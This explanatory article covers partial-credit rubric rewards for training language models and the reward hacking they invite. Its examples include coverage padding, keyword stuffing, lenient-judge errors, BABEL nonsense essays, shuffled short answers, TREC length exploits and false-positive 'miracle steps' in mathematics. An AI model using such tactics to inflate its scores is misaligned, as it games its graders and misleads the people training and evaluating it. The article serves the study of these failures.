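# Partial-credit grading against reference solutions and the exploits it invites

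## How a reference solution is turned into points

Partial-credit grading scores an answer by adding up points for the parts that agree with a reference solution, a worked answer that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. Schoolteachers mark exams this way, and researchers use the same method to train large language models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many answers, and a grader gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely.

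The simpler grader for such training is binary, giving 1 if the final answer matches the reference or a program passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise. Unlike binary grading, partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a blank page, but it also lets a policy collect points without solving the problem. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its training score without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Researchers disagree about whether partial credit leaves less room for reward hacking than binary grading or only allows different kinds, and the answer depends largely on how the points are assigned.

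### From a worked answer to a weighted sum

The first step is to split the reference solution into rubric items, each a single checkable statement about an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call an item "atomic" when the grader only has to decide whether an answer meets it, not to what degree. Each item is then assigned a number of points, called its weight.

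Next a judge, usually another language model (some papers call it the verifier), reads the answer and marks each item as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical grading prompt, which requires a short explanation and a true-or-false mark for every item. Under this prompt, an item with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them, but if the item lists examples after words like "such as", one example is enough.

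Last comes the arithmetic. Write $w_j$ for the weight of item $j$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the item and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earned:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed an early form of this reward for language models in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI paper that later papers use as their standard baseline. They point out that binary grading is a special case of the formula, in which the rubric has one item, worth one point, for a correct final answer.

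Their items came from a language model, which had to write 7 to 20 items for each question from the question and its reference answer, labelling each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. One question in their medical set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer computes a full requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The model wrote seven items for this question. The two Essential items were applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. The others covered the reason for correcting only partly, the steps of the calculation, the patient's data, the meaning of the base deficit, and one pitfall.

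For training, Gunjal and colleagues gave Essential items a fixed value of 1.0, Important items 0.7, Optional items 0.3 and Pitfall items 0.9. The seven items add up to 5.3, so an answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other item would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The prompt that generated the items describes an Essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but missing this one lowers the score by less than a fifth of the total marks.

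Some rubrics also contain items with negative weight, which describe something an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues award those points for avoidance:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j s_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-s_j)}{\sum_j|w_j|}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of clinical consultation, subtracts the penalties from the total instead. It divides the result by the sum of the positive weights alone and limits the score to between 0 and 1. The offset in the *MetaRubric* (2026) formula has the same effect as this subtraction, but the formula doesn't limit the score.

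A presence item rewards an answer for containing something, while an absence item rewards it for avoiding an error or fault. An item with a negative weight can be either kind. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric takes off a point if the answer "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. A policy can avoid that deduction by adding one sentence, so the pitfall is a presence item with its sign reversed. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used made every pitfall begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and only those beginning with "Recommends" can catch bad advice. When they left all the pitfalls out of training, the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that useful pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to foresee how the model will fail.

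### One sum, five answers

A small arithmetic problem shows where the two ways of grading differ. The task is to add up the positive integers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The reference solution adds the multiples of 3 (1683 in total) and the multiples of 5 (950 in total). This counts the multiples of 15 twice, so the solution subtracts their sum, 315, to get 2318. The rubric gives 2 points each for stating 1683 as the sum of the multiples of 3, stating 950 as the sum of the multiples of 5, and identifying 315 as the amount counted twice. It gives 4 points for 2318 as the final answer.

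| Answer | 1683 (2) | 950 (2) | 315 (2) | 2318 (4) | Partial credit | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Honest slip: adds 315, gets 2948 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bogus derivation of 2318 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Method words without numbers, strict judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Method words without numbers, lenient judge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
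| Padded slip: 2948 plus irrelevant and false claims | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The honest slip shows why partial credit is useful. The writer understood the overlap, computed all three sums and got one sign wrong, so 0.6 seems a fair mark.

The bogus derivation might count 61 such numbers, when there are actually 46, and multiply by an average of 38 to get 2318. Binary grading still gives this answer full marks. A solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning is called a false positive, and false positives are the characteristic weakness of binary grading. Partial credit lowers this solution's score to 0.4, below that of the honest slip.

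A response might describe the method as "add the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5, then correct for the multiples of 15, which you have counted twice". A strict judge awards none of the three intermediate items because the response doesn't give their numbers. A lenient judge awards all three because the response mentions each topic. Keyword stuffing is the use of words likely to match an item without making the claim the item requires.

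The padded slip repeats the honest slip and adds that the integers from 1 to 100 sum to 5050, which is true but irrelevant, and that 1683 is prime, which is false. It still scores 0.6. This is coverage padding, which means adding material because some of it may match an item, whether or not it helps the answer. Partial credit also invites a less obvious exploit, in which correct-looking steps lead to a wrong conclusion. Such an answer can look identical to the honest slip, and it earns the same 0.6.

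*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) objects that different combinations of met items can add up to the same reward, so the single number hides which items an answer met. Here, the bogus derivation scores 0.4, and so does an answer that finds 1683 and 950, forgets the overlap and reports 2633.

One could try to get the best of both by mixing the two scores, as *V-Rubrics* (2026) does for questions about images. With half the weight on the binary mark and half on the rubric, the honest slip gets 0.3 and the bogus derivation 0.7. The mixture pulls the policy back towards right answers and, in the same motion, puts the false positive back on top. (*V-Rubrics* adds a veto: a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from both halves.)

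### Why padding costs nothing

The padded slip kept its 0.6 for a reason that holds for any rubric made only of presence items. Take an answer $y$ and append some text $t$. Whatever an item was looking for in $y$ is still there in the longer answer, so $s_j(x,y+t)\ge s_j(x,y)$ for every item. The weights are positive and the divisor does not depend on the answer. Hence

$$R(x,y+t)\ \ge\ R(x,y)$$

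Suppose a new sentence has probability $p_j$ of meeting an item $j$, with weight $w_j$, that the answer had missed. The expected gain is the sum of $p_j w_j$ over the missed items, divided by the total weight. This gain can be tiny but never negative, so a policy that maximizes this reward will tend to include anything with some chance of a match.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fact in information-retrieval terms. A rubric reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that the answer contains, but not precision, the share of the answer's content that is correct and needed. Redundant or false text loses no points unless a rubric item names it, and few items do. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, presence items carried 90.2% of the weight.

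The inequality assumes that the judge marks consistently, which real judges do not always do. A long or self-contradictory answer may lose a mark that its first half had earned. The wording of the items also matters. If the last item in the sum required only that the answer contain 2318, a response with an honest slip could end with "the total is 2948, or possibly 2633 or 2318" and rise from 0.6 to 1.0. Wording the item as "gives 2318 as the final answer" prevents this, at least with a careful judge.

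An absence item violates the inequality. With a 2-point penalty for including claims irrelevant to the sum, the honest slip now scores 8/12 (0.67) under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, and the padded slip scores 6/12 (0.50). A blank page scores 2/12 because it also avoids irrelevant claims.

Before any training, researchers can measure how a real rubric's reward responds to particular changes in an answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on 300 clinical cases, in which the researchers edited an untrained model's answers in set ways and recorded the change in reward. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, which gives an idea of the noise. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. An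 answer could therefore omit that recommendation, name a concrete item without analysing it, and still score well above the original.

### What training does with the scores

A score by itself teaches nothing. What matters is how it compares with the scores of other answers, and the usual way to compare them is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in that work and 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each answer then gets an advantage:

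$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the policy attempts the sum four times and fails each time. One attempt is the honest slip, another doesn't subtract the overlap and reports 2633, a third stops after finding 1683, and the last is a guess. Binary grading gives all four a zero, so every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the four attempts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) is named after this failure, which also occurs when every answer in the group is right.

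Partial credit gives the same four attempts 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (The standard deviation here divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one less gives advantages of about ±1.16 and ±0.39, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) The model can now learn from the differences between the attempts, and in this case it learns the right thing.

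But training reinforces whatever earned the 0.6. The advantages are identical if the padded slip, or the method words under a lenient judge, takes the place of the honest slip. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) also receives the advantage of the whole answer, so the false remark that 1683 is prime is reinforced as much as the correct 950. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, object to rubric rewards for this reason: however many items there are, the policy still receives one score for the entire text. Over many groups, padding should average out if it never matches an item, since it will appear in good and bad answers alike, but it will not if it sometimes matches one.

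The choice of grader can reverse the training signal for a less favourable group of four attempts: the honest slip, the bogus derivation, the method words and the padded slip. Under binary grading, the bogus derivation gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Under partial credit with a lenient judge, the rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so the advantages change sign to −1.73 for the bogus derivation and +0.58 for each of the others. With a strict judge, both slips get +0.82, the bogus derivation gets 0 and the method words get −1.63. This is the most sensible of the three outcomes, though it still rewards the padded slip as much as the honest one.

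Dividing by the standard deviation turns a trivial difference in rubric points into a strong training signal whenever nothing else separates the answers. The lenient scores in that group differ by only 0.2 and the binary scores by a full point, yet the advantages are equally large. Normalizing within the group also makes the choice between the two formulas for negative weights mostly immaterial, because each is the same weighted total, shifted and rescaled, and normalizing removes both changes. Only the cut-off at zero makes a difference, because it gives all answers with more penalties than points the same score.

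### Why trainers want partial credit anyway

One reason to give partial credit is that a policy almost never solves some problems, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the "dead zone". On that paper's hard set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of problems within 16 tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the model's performance and the share of problems on which every sampled answer failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a worse model will fail more problems outright whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, for a service the company is now winding down, also warns that a model with no successes at a task cannot bootstrap its way to any. OpenAI's *Graders* guide recommends "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", along with a guard against reward hacking.

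Other methods get out of the dead zone without partial credit. *Max Out GRPO Signal* keeps the binary mark but gives the policy the opening of the reference solution, adjusting how much it reveals until some attempts succeed. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* also keeps the binary mark, but drops the comparison with the group and assigns +1 to every correct answer and −1 to every wrong one. Some point-based rewards still leave finishing the task as the best policy, as in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026).

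The case is stronger for open-ended questions, such as how to reply to a worried patient, because they have no single correct answer for binary grading to match. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters on their medical and science rubrics and compared it with models trained using a judge that gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench is itself graded by rubric, so part of the larger gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. That is less likely to explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

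That best variant showed the judge the list of items and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. Training also worked better on rubrics written with the reference answer in view, which led to a score of 35.9% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without it and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

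### The judge's mistakes and the rubric's gaps

The method words and the padded slip both scored 0.6, but for different reasons. The rubric required 1683, and the lenient judge mistakenly gave the points to the method words, which never mention it. The padded slip scored 0.6 without any judge error, since even the strictest judge would agree that it states the three numbers. The fault there is in the rubric, which has no item for irrelevant or false remarks.

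Mahmoud and colleagues built their study around separating judge error from omissions in the rubric, and their method is simple enough to reuse. They measure judge error by having a panel of three stronger models re-mark the same answers against the same rubric items. Any gap between the two scores comes from the original judge. They find omissions by asking strong models to compare answers with the rubric and then without it. If the answer that wins with the rubric loses without it, the rubric is missing something that matters.

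The judge errors they collected fall into a few types. A judge may accept one half of a two-part requirement, infer a claim that the answer never states, or give credit for the right general topic, as the lenient judge did with the method words. Undeserved credit made up between about 4% and 37% of all item marks, depending on which candidate judge they tested. *MetaRubric* has another check, for what it calls "vacuous credit", which is to remove from the answer the evidence an item requires and see whether the judge still awards the points. For the sum, this would mean deleting 1683 and grading again.

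The two faults need different fixes. A better judge gives the method words zero points but doesn't change the padded slip's score. Adding a rubric item that penalizes irrelevant claims lowers the padded slip's score, but it also gives a weak judge another item to misgrade.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the points is itself a third source of error. In a sum, an answer can miss the decision that matters and recover the points with easier material, as the bicarbonate answer with the wrong dose did. Although this could also be classed as omission, because the rubric doesn't record that the dose is indispensable, giving the dose more weight only increases the points lost by missing it. To make it indispensable, the formula has to count some items only together. If all four items in the sum count only as a set, the full solution scores 1 and every other answer scores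 0. This removes the reward for padding and for the bogus derivation, and it returns the four failed attempts to zero.

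## Keyword stuffing and fact listing in older automatic scoring

Automatic scoring had two problems long before anyone trained a language model on rubric points. Programs that marked essays and exam answers gave credit for words even when the answer made no claim with them. The second problem, rubrics that ignore irrelevant text, appeared in 2003, when assessors in a US government evaluation of question-answering systems began scoring answers against lists of facts. No model was trained on these scores, so the exploits came from critics, researchers and, in one case, a competitor.

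### Gibberish with top marks

When Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, he distinguished the qualities a marker cares about from the stand-ins a computer can count. For example, people with good diction tend to use less common words, so a program can count the words missing from a list of common ones. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that essay scoring has changed little since. His main target is e-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants. E-rater measured vocabulary by the rarity and length of words, and development and organization by the number and average length of paragraphs. ETS weighted the measures so that the total matched, as closely as possible, the marks human readers had given a large collection of student essays.

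The total is a weighted sum, like a rubric reward, but it is computed from features that good essays usually have, without a reference solution. Perelman compares these features to a house full of books, whose owner is probably well read, although interior decorators can also buy books by the foot.

In an early ETS study, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists to submit essays that the program would misjudge. They warned that e-rater might not evaluate writing accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. In a later summary, also titled *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) credit the study with the flags that ETS added to later versions. According to Perelman, the flags came to cover heavy repetition, off-topic text, restatement of the question, unusual length and essays whose organization the program could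 not parse.

None of this stopped the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which Perelman and three undergraduates wrote over four weekly meetings in 2014. Given one to three keywords, BABEL produces pages of nonsense full of rare words. One essay that received a top mark includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." All four scoring engines the group could access gave such essays high scores.

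To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use a GRE practice site, which returned scores for 38 BABEL essays. Sixteen scored 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, 18 scored 5 and four scored 4. BABEL normally generated about 500 words, so he made longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs. His web page *BABEL Generator* lists each essay's score and word count, and the longer essays generally scored higher. Of the 21 essays with at least 950 words, 14 scored 6 and seven scored 5. Only two of the 17 shorter essays scored 6, and four of the five with fewer than 600 words scored 4. The site had a length limit, however, and did not score an essay of 1,071 words.

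ETS researchers had reported, also in 2014, that replacing ordinary words with longer and rarer ones raised scores only modestly. Perelman objects that they replaced just 5% of the words, or ten in a 200-word essay. The two results are compatible, and BABEL's extreme use of such words is weak evidence of what a student could manage by hand. There is some evidence from real candidates, though, as ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human readers did. They suggested memorized passages as one possible explanation, since a human reader may notice that such a passage is off topic while the program rewards its grammar and structure.

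*Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023) describes the defence against BABEL, a patented classifier that learns to separate computer-generated nonsense from good-faith essays. Perelman objects that flagging an essay does not change how e-rater scores it. In data that the same three researchers published in 2018, a newer e-rater still gave BABEL essays mostly 4s on one GRE task, mostly 3s on the other, and almost all 5s on a task that required comparing two sources. He adds that no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room, but anyone can memorize long words and inflate paragraphs, and he doubts that the detector would catch that. Perelman is a committed opponent of machine scoring and did not test this last point, though the scores come from ETS itself.

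### Shuffled words and random letters

Short exam answers should be harder to fake than essays because they are marked for specific content, such as what pandas eat in a biology answer. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested how well this holds in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*. They trained two scoring programs on real student answers to ten exam questions from a public dataset, each marked from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3. One program was a conventional statistical classifier that used fragments of two to five characters and sequences of up to five words. The other was a neural network.

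The researchers then generated 25,000 fake answers, 1,000 by each of 25 methods. The crudest method drew letters at random. Others strung together fragments or phrases from general English or from students' answers, listed nouns related to the question, shuffled the words of a correct answer, or had the early language model GPT-2 continue the opening of a real answer. A fake counted as accepted if a program gave it any mark above zero, even if that was only partial credit.

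On average, the classifier accepted about 23% of the fake answers and the neural network about 47%, even though the network graded real answers better. Its agreement with human markers on real answers was 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the classifier, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accuracy on honest answers, which developers usually use to validate scorers, was therefore a poor guide to how a scorer would handle dishonest ones.

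Fake answers made from the students' own vocabulary did better than those made from general English. Shuffled correct answers were the most effective fakes against the classifier on average, and in the worst case 60% of them passed. A scorer that counts only single words must give "Pandas like to eat bamboo" and "bamboo Pandas eat like to" the same mark because they contain the same words, even though the second makes no claim. The classifier also counted word sequences, most of which shuffling destroys, but it gave enough credit for single words and fragments that many shuffled answers still passed.

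The string in the paper's title came from the random-letter method, and the classifier gave it full marks on a chemistry question because it contained the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". These pairs are common in words that good answers used, such as "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is also the abbreviation for kilogram. The classifier accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers on that question, and the neural network did the same on a physics question. These were the worst questions for each program, and most of the others were much less vulnerable.

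Character fragments let a scorer recognize "bambboo" as a misspelling of bamboo, and a student who knows the biology shouldn't lose the mark for spelling. Any defence that requires cleaner text makes the scorer less tolerant of misspellings. When Ding and colleagues removed the character fragments and single words from the classifier, it rejected every fake of most types but still accepted some of the answers built from word sequences. It also did worse on real answers with many spelling errors. Adding information about grammar improved the rejection rate by less than two percentage points.

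The best compromise was to add 1,000 shuffled answers to the classifier's training data as examples of what to reject. This blocked most of the fakes and reduced accuracy on real answers the least. The researchers also tried screening answers before scoring and sending suspicious ones to a teacher. A filter that counted non-words worked fairly well and wrongly stopped about 3.6% of real answers. A filter for unfamiliar vocabulary stopped more than half of them.

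### Nuggets and the price of length

Human assessors don't mistake a shuffled sentence for a claim, so an evaluation that uses them should avoid the first fault. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used human assessors and ran into the second. In 2003 its question-answering track introduced definition questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" A good answer to such a question is a collection of facts.

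*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot study for the scoring. An assessor writes a list of "nuggets", which are facts that an answer either contains or doesn't, so the list is in effect a rubric of presence items. Some nuggets are vital, meaning that a good definition must include them, while the others are welcome but unnecessary. The assessor then marks the nuggets that appear in each system's answer. According to *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2004), assessors match nuggets by meaning rather than wording and count each one once, however often an answer repeats it.

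An answer's recall, the share of the vital nuggets it contained, was easy to compute. Measuring precision would have required the assessors to count every fact in the answer, listed or not, which they found unworkable in a trial. Because a system could get perfect recall by returning the entire document collection, Voorhees used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget in the answer, vital or not, added 100 non-space characters to the answer's allowance, and only text beyond that allowance lowered the score.

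Let $r$ be the number of vital nuggets in the answer, $a$ the number of other nuggets in it, $V$ the number of vital nuggets on the list and $l$ the length of the answer in characters. Recall is $R=r/V$ and the allowance is $\alpha=100(r+a)$. Precision is $P=1$ if the answer stays within the allowance. Otherwise it is

$$P=1-\frac{l-\alpha}{l}=\frac{\alpha}{l}$$

An F-score then combines the two, with a number $\beta$ that sets the importance of recall:

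$$F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{F_\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta^2+1}\cdot\frac{1}{P}+\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+1}\cdot\frac{1}{R}$$

The second form shows how strongly the score can lean towards recall. TREC used $\beta=5$ in 2003. Because the formula squares $\beta$, $1/P$ gets a weight of 1/26, or about 4%, and $1/R$ gets the other 96%. Voorhees describes this setting as making recall five times as important as precision, but the weight on $1/R$ is 25 times the weight on $1/P$.

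A nugget that isn't vital adds nothing to recall and only raises the answer's length allowance by 100 characters. An answer with every optional fact and no vital one therefore scores zero. This is stricter than the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, in which Optional items earn points.

*Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reprints the answer key for the question "What is the Cassini space probe?". The key lists eight vital nuggets, including the plutonium power source and the seven-year journey, and eight others. To see how the formula scores long answers, suppose a short answer states six of the vital nuggets in 500 characters, a long answer contains the same six scattered through 4,000 characters of copied sentences, and another answer of that length happens to include all eight. To keep the arithmetic simple, none of the three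 contains any other nugget.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F, β = 1 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, six vital nuggets | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Long, the same six | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Long, all eight | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

When recall and precision are weighted equally, padding the six facts to eight times the length lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.25. At $\beta=5$ the same padding lowers it by only 0.11. If the additional 3,500 characters contain one more vital nugget, the long answer scores the same as the short one, and with two more it scores much higher. A system that can't tell which sentences matter should therefore return a lot of them.

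BBN Technologies, a research company that took part in the 2003 track, tried almost exactly this. *TREC2003 QA at BBN* (Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel, 2003) describes a deliberately simple baseline that the company submitted after its official entries, so that every group could calibrate its results. For each question, the program copied the sentences that mentioned the subject from the top 1,000 retrieved documents. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared, and stopped once the answer exceeded 4,000 characters. BBN chose such a high limit because the F-score favoured recall.

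NIST's assessors gave the baseline a score of 0.49, higher than every entry except BBN's own three, which scored between 0.520 and 0.555. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) reports a median of 0.192. Voorhees calculated that two systems' scores had to differ by about 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. By that standard, the winning system, which used parsers and hand-written extraction rules, was not clearly better than the baseline, which just copied out sentences.

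Xu and colleagues suggested that this happened either because the technology was immature or because long answers had "fooled" a score that gave too much weight to recall. Hildebrandt and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation when they rescored the answers with other values of $\beta$. Their system at MIT had scored 0.309 with answers that averaged 620 characters, against 2,059 for the winner. At $\beta=1$ the MIT system scored almost the same as the winner and much better than the baseline. The first explanation may also hold. The baseline's mean score of 0.49 at $\beta=5$ is possible only if it found at least 47% of the vital nuggets on average, so its long answers did contain much of what the assessors wanted.

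There was some reason to emphasize recall. In the pilot, assessors also gave each answer an overall mark for content and organization, and the two systems they liked best wrote around 1,000 characters per answer. With less weight on recall, a system that averaged 165 characters rose from fourth place to first. Voorhees called the $\beta$ value of 5 arbitrary, and Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that no value is correct for everyone, since a student writing a term paper wants more information than someone reading on a small screen. TREC lowered $\beta$ to 3 in 2004, which is enough to rank the short answer to the Cassini question above both long ones again.

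Whatever the value of $\beta$, a length allowance counts only characters, so it penalizes a false sentence exactly as much as an equally long true one that isn't on the list. Plenty of true statements weren't on the lists. Hildebrandt and colleagues point out, for example, that the key for "What are fractals?" did not mention that simple formulas can describe them. The lack of an extra penalty for falsehood mattered little in 2003, when most systems copied sentences from newspapers and had few opportunities to invent anything, but a language model that writes its own sentences has many more.

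The assessors were not fully consistent either. MIT submitted the same definition answers three times and received 0.309, 0.282 and 0.282. On the question about Alger Hiss, the same answer scored 0.671 once and zero twice.

### From nuggets back to word overlap

Human marking was slow, and a research group that changed its system might have to wait for the next yearly evaluation to get a comparable score. Lin and Demner-Fushman therefore automated the marking with a measure called Pourpre, which estimates whether an answer contains a nugget from the words the two share. Its rankings of systems in the 2003 to 2005 tracks correlated highly with the official ones. As with e-rater, though, this agreement was found on answers that nobody had written to exploit the measure.

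Word overlap can miss that an answer is wrong, as one of their own examples shows. A nugget about the disease shingles reads "tropical [sic] capsaicin relieves pain of shingles", and one system returned a passage about an epilepsy drug that relieves pain from shingles. The passage contains three of the nugget's five content words, but it names the wrong drug, and the human assessor rejected it.

Language-model judges can now match by meaning without a human assessor, and a list of shuffled nouns should score much lower with them than it did with the scorers of 2020. The judge errors that Mahmoud and colleagues collected and the clinical test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show that milder forms of keyword stuffing still work.

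Some training methods still use word overlap itself as a reward. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, train language models on mathematics with a reward that has three parts: a binary mark for the final answer, a term for following the required format, and a term for similarity to the reference solution. They add the last one to separate near misses from complete nonsense. The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers originally developed for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then recall is $L/n$, precision is $L/m$, and weighting them equally gives

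$$\text{ROUGE-L}_{F1}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

This is harder to exploit than a count of matching words. Shuffling breaks up the common series, and padding increases $m$, which lowers the score unless enough of the added text matches.

But ROUGE-L doesn't measure whether the mathematics is right. Suppose the reference solution for the sum of the numbers below 100 divisible by 3 or 5 is "The multiples of 3 sum to 1683 and the multiples of 5 sum to 950. Subtract 315 to get 2318." That is 20 words, counting each number as one. An answer that copies this but ends "Add 315 to get 2948" differs in two words and scores 0.90. A correct answer by another route, "List all 46 numbers and add them in order, which gives 2318", shares only "and" and "2318" with the reference, in that order, and scores 4/32, or 0.125.

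Whether this does harm depends on the weight of the similarity term, $\gamma$. If both answers follow the required format, the correct one earns $1+0.125\gamma$ and the wrong one $0.90\gamma$, so the correct one scores higher as long as $\gamma$ is below about 1.29. Yuan and colleagues don't state their weight. When every attempt at a problem fails, any positive weight makes training favor the failures that most resemble the reference. This helps if the closest failure is a real attempt with a small error, but it also rewards a policy for reproducing the usual phrases of a worked solution without doing the calculation.

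Yuan and colleagues report that the similarity term improved results on AIME, a competition-mathematics benchmark. Their full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 75.40% under ordinary GRPO to 76.49%. Since these gains are in final answers, the reward evidently didn't seriously misdirect the policy. The paper doesn't test whether the policy also learned to imitate the wording of reference solutions, which final-answer accuracy wouldn't reveal.

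## Correct answers from unsound steps under binary grading

Final-answer accuracy also hides false positives, like the bogus derivation of 2318. A policy that earns full marks by guessing or remembering answers is hacking its reward as much as one that pads. In mathematics this is the best argument for partial credit. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a paper first posted in October 2025, make it in the most detail. (They are a different group from the *LambdaPO* researchers.)

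### Six kinds of false positive

The researchers took four model-generated solutions to each of 170 problems from mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the solutions and proposed a first list of error types. Four PhD students then reviewed the solutions by hand, and this process yielded six kinds of false positive.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Why the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|
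| Inductive overgeneralization | The solution tests a few small cases and declares a general rule | The rule happens to hold where the question needs it |
| Outcome irrelevance | It contains an error in a part that the question doesn't use | The error never reaches the answer, or a second error cancels it |
| Neglected operational preconditions | It divides by a variable without ruling out zero, for example | The forgotten case adds or removes no solutions |
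| Unverified assumptions | It assumes, say, that a maximum occurs when all the variables are equal | The assumption happens to be true |
| Numerical coincidence | It uses an invalid method | The numbers happen to agree |
| Miracle steps | It jumps from wrong or confused work to the correct answer | Nothing in the working explains it |

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, only by coincidence. Contest answer formats create more of these coincidences. If a problem asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability, then a wrong probability of 9/20 gives the same 29 as the correct 7/22. As an example of a miracle step, the researchers describe a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and states on the next line that x = 73, which is correct.

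The number of false positives a study finds depends on which errors it counts. A teacher might forgive a solution for not saying that x isn't zero, but could hardly forgive the jump from −827 to 73. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also counted unexplained jumps, but let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues count those errors, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

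### How often binary grading rewards them

Yuan and colleagues report that human annotators checked answers to a set of challenge problems from four leading models of September 2025. The annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The o4-mini figure may be too high because the model tended to leave out steps that the annotators needed to see. Rates on ordinary problems could be quite different.

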